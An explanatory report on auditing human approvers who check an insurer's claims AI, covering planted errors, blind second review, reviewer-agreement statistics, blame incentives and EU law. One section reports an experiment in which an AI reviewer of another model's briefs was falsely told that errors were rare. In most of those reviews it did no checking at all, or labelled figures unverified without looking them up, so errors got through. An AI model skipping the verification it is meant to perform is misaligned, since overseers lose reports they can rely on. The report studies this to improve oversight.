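Hofer and Schwaninger advise against relying on the hit rate alone in airport screening. The insurer also needs clean controls, which are claims whose AI output it has confirmed to be right, so that it can measure false overrides and calculate J. With 30 planted errors and 30 controls, an approver whose true J is 0.55 will usually score between about 0.36 and 0.74. A control may contain a mistake that everyone has overlooked. Zubeldia and colleagues checked every clear objection to their clean papers before counting it as a false alarm, and the insurer should likewise check each override of a control before counting it as false.

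**Secrecy.** Approvers can know that the programme exists as long as they can't recognise the planted claims. An odd file number or a customer with no payment history could reveal that a claim is planted. Approvers also talk to each other, so the insurer should vary the names, dates and amounts while keeping the flaw and its difficulty the same. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its planted images every year.

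A planted refusal must never reach a real customer. The safest method is to invent the whole claim, but a convincing fire claim with photographs and invoices takes a long time to make. The insurer can instead change the AI's output on a real claim, hold back the approver's decision, and send the original to a colleague. This delays a real customer's payment, so it suits claims that aren't urgent. The software should place the hold before the approver sees the claim, because someone adding holds afterwards will eventually miss one. The insurer must also list planted claims in a separate record, so that nobody later counts them as passed errors or uses them to train the AI.

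### Counting the checks as well as the catches

When an approver misses a planted error, either she didn't look at the evidence or she looked and misjudged it. Lijo's experiment separates these two explanations, but it tested AI reviewers, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

An AI model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts and asked another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to review them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the software counted the lookups.

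When Lijo allowed the reviewer a fixed number of lookups, it caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Across these tests, the reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from another company, but between 44% and 67% of each of the other kinds of error.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, and the reviewer chose how much to check.

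| What Lijo told the reviewer about the error rate | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs that still contained a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

In a third set of reviews, Lijo gave the false figure but also told the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Across all three sets, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed the error.

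Checking nothing was sensible given what the reviewer had been told. Lijo had instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours, which makes a full check worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong, and it had been falsely told that 3% were. People may react differently, but an employer that tells approvers the AI is 99% accurate should find out whether that is true before it blames them for checking too little.

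The insurer could borrow the method by logging which documents an approver opens on each planted claim. An approver who never opened the document that contradicts the AI can't have weighed it, but if she opened it and still approved the claim, the insurer can't tell from the log whether she read it.

### Blind second review

Planted errors measure how well an approver catches the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The insurer can find out how she handles the AI's natural errors by having someone else decide a random sample of her past claims from scratch.

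The sample has to include both approved and overridden claims, because the detection rate depends on the errors in each. The insurer can sample overrides more heavily, since there are fewer of them, as long as it scales the results for each group to the group's full size.

Suppose the insurer rechecks the approver who handled 1,000 complex claims, reviewing all 105 of her overrides and a random 200 of her 895 approvals. It finds that the AI was wrong on 60 of the overridden claims and about 9 of the sampled approvals. Each sampled approval represents about 4.5 approvals, so she passed around 40 errors. She therefore caught 60 of about 100 errors, a detection rate of about 60%. Without scaling up the sample, the insurer would calculate 60 out of 69, or 87%.

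The estimate is still rough. The 200 approvals could easily contain from 4 to 14 errors by chance, which would put her detection rate between 49% and 77%.

The second reviewers should work from a copy of the file as it stood when the approver signed, with her name, notes and decision removed. They should not see anything that happened later, because knowing how a case ended makes reviewers harsher. If the question is whether the AI was wrong, they should reach their own answer before they see its proposal, which might otherwise sway them as it may have swayed her. If the question is whether a competent approver would have noticed the error, they need to see what she saw, including the proposal.

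At least two people should review some of the same claims independently, so that the insurer can measure how far they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If two reviewers each call a random 5% of claims wrong, they will agree on 90.5% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

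Reviewers who agree on 95% of these claims have a kappa of only 0.47.

### Correcting for the second reviewers' own errors

Second reviewers' mistakes can make a good approver look bad. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks all 1,000 claims and recognises 90% of the wrong outputs, but also calls 5% of the correct ones wrong.

| | AI outputs that are wrong | Outputs the reviewer calls wrong |
|---|---|---|
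| Among the 105 overrides | 60 | 54 + 2 = 56 |
| Among the 895 approvals | 40 | 36 + 43 = 79 |
| Approver's detection rate | 60% | 42% |

Most of the approved outputs were correct, so even a 5% rate of false accusations adds more apparent errors than the approver really passed. If the insurer knows the reviewer's two rates, it can undo the damage:

true share wrong = (share the reviewer calls wrong − 5%) / (90% − 5%)

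The reviewer calls 8.8% of the approvals wrong, and the formula gives the true share of wrong approvals, 4.5%. The insurer could measure the reviewer's rates by planting known errors and clean controls among the claims she rechecks.

If it has no claims with known answers, it can estimate the rates from the pattern of agreement between several reviewers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. Their model assumes that each case has a true answer nobody can see, and that each reviewer has their own chance of being right about each kind of case. The calculation goes round in a loop:

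1. Guess the true answer for each claim, for instance by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each reviewer's detection rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability that the AI was wrong on each claim, giving more weight to accurate reviewers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Weighting reviewers by their error rates can change a verdict. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, and three reviewers each detect 80% of wrong outputs and call 5% of correct ones wrong. If two of them call an output wrong and the third calls it right, the probability that it is wrong is 86%. If one of the two who called it wrong instead has a 30% rate of calling correct outputs wrong, the probability falls to 50%.

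Without further information, the model needs at least three reviewers. It estimates the AI's error rate and two rates for each reviewer, so three reviewers mean seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' frequencies sum to one, they give seven independent numbers. Two reviewers give only three numbers for five unknowns. The original approver can serve as the third reviewer if the insurer treats her override as a vote that the AI was wrong. The model then estimates her detection rate and false override rate directly.

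The model's weakest assumption is that the reviewers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If the laboratory report on the fire is in an archive that nobody opens, all three will say that the refusal was right, and the model will count their agreement as strong evidence. More reviewers won't help unless one of them searches the archive. Some claims are also harder for everybody, so reviewers err on the same ones and can look more accurate than they are.

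### Cost and deception

On complex claims, a test with 30 planted errors and 30 controls takes each approver about 20 hours, or 4,000 hours for a staff of 200. The second review of 305 claims would take 102 hours per approver, or about 20,000 hours for all 200, and twice that with two reviewers. Second reviews would be practical for a few approvers whose planted-error results were alarming. The insurer could also review one sample from the whole department to estimate how many errors get through overall, but this would reveal little about any individual approver.

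Planted errors cost less but require the insurer to deceive its approvers, who believe they are deciding real customers' claims. Announcing the programme reduces the deception without revealing which claims are planted. The airport screeners knew the system monitored them, and their scores still predicted their results on the covert tests. The insurer should also say beforehand who will see the results and what they may lead to. If it presents the programme as training and then uses a score to dismiss someone, approvers will have good reason to distrust what it says about the next programme.

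The insurer should test planted errors against its own natural errors before it uses planted-error results to discipline approvers. It could give a group of approvers both a planted-error test and a blind second review, then see whether those who catch more planted errors also catch more natural ones. If the planted test has a reliability of 0.7 and the second review 0.3, the correlation between the two scores will on average be at most 0.46, so a modest correlation from a few dozen people would be inconclusive. Lijo planned a similar comparison but couldn't make it because the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

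## How do approvers behave once errors are counted against them?

Counting an approver's errors can change how she works, and none of the measures so far account for this. Once she knows what the insurer counts, the safest decision for her may no longer be the best one for the customer.

### What each scoring rule rewards

Suppose an approver reads a disputed fire claim and thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI's proposal is wrong. Approving a wrong proposal does 4 points of harm. Overriding a correct one does 1 point, because a colleague has to redo the work. On average, approving this proposal does 1.2 points of harm (30% × 4) and overriding it does 0.7 (70% × 1), so she should override it. Whether she does may depend on which errors the insurer counts against her.

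| What the insurer counts against her | Expected penalty for approving | Expected penalty for overriding | Safer choice for her | Chance of an AI error above which overriding is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed errors only | 1.2 | 0 | Override | 0% |
| Every override, at 1 point each | 0 | 1 | Approve | Never |
| Passed errors and false overrides, by harm done | 1.2 | 0.7 | Override | 20% |
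| The same, plus 2 points for each false override | 1.2 | 2.1 | Approve | 43% |

Counting only the errors the approver lets through leads her to the right choice here by luck, since overriding would also be safer for her if the chance of an error were 1%. Under either of the first two rules, her safer choice is the same whatever the file contains, so she has no reason to open it. An insurer that penalises overrides therefore rewards approving files without reading them.

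Few approvers would override everything, but many might lower their threshold for overriding. In the earlier signal-detection example, an approver could raise her detection rate from 60% to 85% by letting her false override rate rise from 5% to 20%. On 1,000 routine claims, her passed errors would fall from 4 to 1.5, and her false overrides would rise from about 50 to 198. An insurer that counted only passed errors would record a large improvement.

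The extra penalty in the last row follows a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They assume that a mistake is worse for the decision maker if she went against the algorithm's recommendation, perhaps because it triggers an audit or because she regrets it more. In the model, she then follows the recommendation too often, and the organisation loses the benefit of some information that she had and the algorithm lacked. As one remedy, they propose that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is least certain. The insurer could hide the AI's proposal on low-confidence claims, so that approvers would have nothing to contradict. But approvers would also lose any information the proposal contained, and the idea is theoretical, with no data from real decision makers to support it.

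Even a rule that weighs both kinds of mistake correctly can count only the mistakes that somebody finds. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that lenders may become harsher because nobody sees how rejected loans would have turned out. The insurer's approvers may instead become more lenient, because customers appeal against refusals but seldom report overpayments. If 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of wrong payments are discovered, and the penalty for each is the same, an approver protects her record by paying every claim unless she is at least 89% sure that refusing is right.

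### Bail judges who could point to a recommendation

If following a recommendation protects people from blame, we would expect them to follow it more often, even when it tells them nothing new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this with bail decisions in Kentucky. Court officers there already used a checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, and could tell the judge the rating over the phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The ratings stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

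Before the law, judges granted lenient bail in 32% of cases, although about 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk. Albright used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, for which the law recommended lenient bail, with high-risk cases, for which it recommended nothing. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in the low- and moderate-risk group.

Part of that rise may have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, though judges had little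 need of a rating to see that they were low-risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges because the legislature would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the recommendation was part of a statute and some judges may simply have felt that they ought to respect it. The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people.

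Similarly, if the insurer replaced a risk score on the approver's screen with the word "refuse", approvers would probably agree with the AI more often, even if they read each file as carefully as before. A manager who saw only the approval rate might mistake this for laziness.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

An approver can also protect her record by avoiding hard cases, as some heart surgeons seem to have done. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

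*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It measured how ill patients were by the amount of hospital care they had received in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.74% to 5.30% less ill relative to patients in other states. Heart-attack patients, whom hospitals admit as emergencies and can't easily select, showed no such decline.

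The published rates were adjusted for risk, but Dranove and colleagues explain why a surgeon might still gain by avoiding the sickest patients. She can see risks the database doesn't record, such as the severity of a patient's diabetes. Sick patients' results may also vary more unpredictably, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation that a few lucky survivals would barely improve. Good and poor surgeons also probably differ most in their results with very sick patients, so a poor surgeon is hard to detect if she operates on healthy ones.

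Cleo, who approves every claim unread, also has good reason to volunteer for the windscreen queue, where claims are routine. On 1,000 routine claims she passes 10 errors where the reference group would pass 4, which could be bad luck. On 1,000 complex claims she would pass 100 where the group would pass 40, too large a difference to be luck. A careful approver might also volunteer for the windscreen queue if she distrusts the insurer's case-mix adjustment.

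Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good in the short run. Bypass surgery became more common, but only among healthier patients. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The one benefit was that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them.

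Other researchers dispute how much selection took place. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, examined whether elderly patients in New York had lost access to surgery. The share who went to another state for surgery fell slightly, from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. These figures make it unlikely that surgeons were turning away many patients, but they end in 1992, the year New York began to name individual surgeons. Dranove and colleagues also object that if surgeons reject the sickest patients, death rates after surgery will fall even if nobody operates better.

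Surveys disagree too. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the reports, while other surveys found little effect on decisions. In a survey of New York surgeons described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass, which the state reported, than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, which it didn't. Risk alone can't explain that preference, though surgeons may not do what they say in a survey.

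The evidence suggests that some surgeons chose which patients to treat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An approver has fewer chances to choose her cases than a surgeon does, unless the insurer lets her skip claims. She could still avoid a claim by asking the customer for one more document and leaving the claim open until a colleague's shift.

### How jurors treat doctors who contradict an AI

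Some approvers also have to consider how a court would judge them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a patient with bleeding in the brain:

| What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
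|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, the share of participants who blamed her was almost 20 percentage points higher when she missed bleeding that the AI had found than when she used no AI. A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to report bleeding whenever the AI did, whatever she saw on the scan. Some patients would then have needless tests, but they are less likely to sue than patients whose bleeding is missed.

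Telling participants about the AI's error rate made them more lenient. When an approver misses an AI error, an insurer could likewise tell whoever judges the case how often the AI is wrong on such claims and how often other approvers miss those mistakes.

The radiologist's way of working also affected the verdict. In a follow-up experiment, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, but only 53% faulted one who had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants. Reading twice seems to make the radiologist look more careful, but it may not improve accuracy.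 In the heart-sound trial, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice did no better than the others.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) varied both the AI's advice and the doctor's response. Their fictional doctor gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the patient came to harm. They had 1,202 American adults rate how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

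| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended that dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's agreement raised the decision's rating by a modest 0.42 points, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale. The result replicates an earlier American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, with new participants. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts, 248 doctors also rated the nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The AI's agreement made no significant difference to their ratings of the standard dose.

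All these participants read short descriptions and didn't hear witnesses or deliberate. The experiments measure how people assign blame, not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it. Radiologists do follow wrong AI advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, they missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. But the researchers attribute this to the AI's apparent authority, and a radiologist who trusts the AI may follow it without fearing a lawsuit.

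### The case for not punishing honest mistakes

An approver sometimes realises the next morning that she approved a wrong refusal. If she reports it, the insurer can correct the decision before the customer suffers. But suppose she loses 4 points for each known error, and this one has a 30% chance of being discovered if she doesn't report it. She would lose 4 points by reporting it and an average of 1.2 by saying nothing.

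In aviation and healthcare, an approach called "just culture" is meant to remove this reason for silence. The organisation asks people to report honest mistakes so that everyone can learn from them, and doesn't punish people for making them. It still disciplines recklessness and deliberate violations. If the insurer did this, an error that an approver reported herself would not count against her. With that protection, she could also say that the screen was confusing or the quota too high without seeming to make excuses.

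*The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a questionnaire in which 90% of heart and chest surgeons thought that hospitals should collect individual surgeons' results but not publish them. Surgeons have an obvious interest in giving that answer, but it suggests that they object less to measurement than to publication.

The usual objection is that a careless approver won't change. An approver like Carl, who never opens a file, won't notice errors and so has none to report. Coaching won't help if he ignores it, and his customers will keep getting wrong refusals.

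This is a good objection to a blanket amnesty, but a just culture doesn't require one. Approving hundreds of disputed fire claims without opening them is a choice, and the insurer can discipline Carl for it if it has evidence. If the insurer bases discipline only on random audits and planted errors, and uses approvers' own reports only for learning, an honest approver loses nothing by reporting her mistakes. The protection should cover only errors she reports before anyone else finds them. Otherwise, people will wait to report an error until an appeal arrives.

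Shortcuts that everybody takes are difficult to judge. If the whole team skims routine claims to meet the quota, a manager may call the practice normal until a newspaper reports on one of those claims, and then call it reckless. The insurer can limit such reversals by writing down beforehand which shortcuts it accepts.

### What the approver is entitled to know

To be fair to the approver, the insurer should tell her before it starts counting which errors count, over what period, and whether the result can affect her pay or her job. Telling her this makes the measure easier to game, but as with planted errors, the insurer needn't say which claims it will check.

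The insurer should also give the approver the list of claims behind her score, the expected number of errors for each, and a summary of her colleagues' case mix that leaves out their names.

With that information, an approver can contest the case-mix adjustment. Suppose she passed 15 errors on 900 claims logged as routine and 100 logged as complex. Her expected number of errors is 7.6, and an ordinary colleague would pass 15 or more only about 1% of the time. She argues that 50 of the claims logged as routine were really complex. If she is right, and the reference group's labels are correct, her expected number rises to 9.4. An ordinary colleague would then pass 15 or more about 6% of the time, and the insurer would no longer flag her under its 2.5% rule.

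The insurer should have someone who doesn't know the outcomes or which approver handled each claim recheck the difficulty labels on a random sample of claims from the approver and her colleagues. It shouldn't simply accept the 50 claims she picks, because every approver could find some that were harder than labeled.

In the EU, the GDPR already gives approvers some protection. An error count with an approver's name on it is personal data, so she can ask for a copy and have inaccuracies corrected. If software cut her bonus or dismissed her without meaningful human involvement, the restrictions on solely automated decisions would protect her as they protect the insurer's customers.

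The AI Act will add further duties if the insurer uses AI to judge its approvers. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits. A model that scores approvers for carelessness would normally be high-risk, and so would one that sends Ben the hardest fire claims because of his record. A spreadsheet that divides observed errors by expected ones probably wouldn't count as an AI system at all. The insurer has to classify any AI tool that judges approvers separately from its claims AI, so that tool could be high-risk even if the claims AI isn't.

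These duties apply from 2 December 2027, under the revised timetable for Annex III. Employers will then have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Workers will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.
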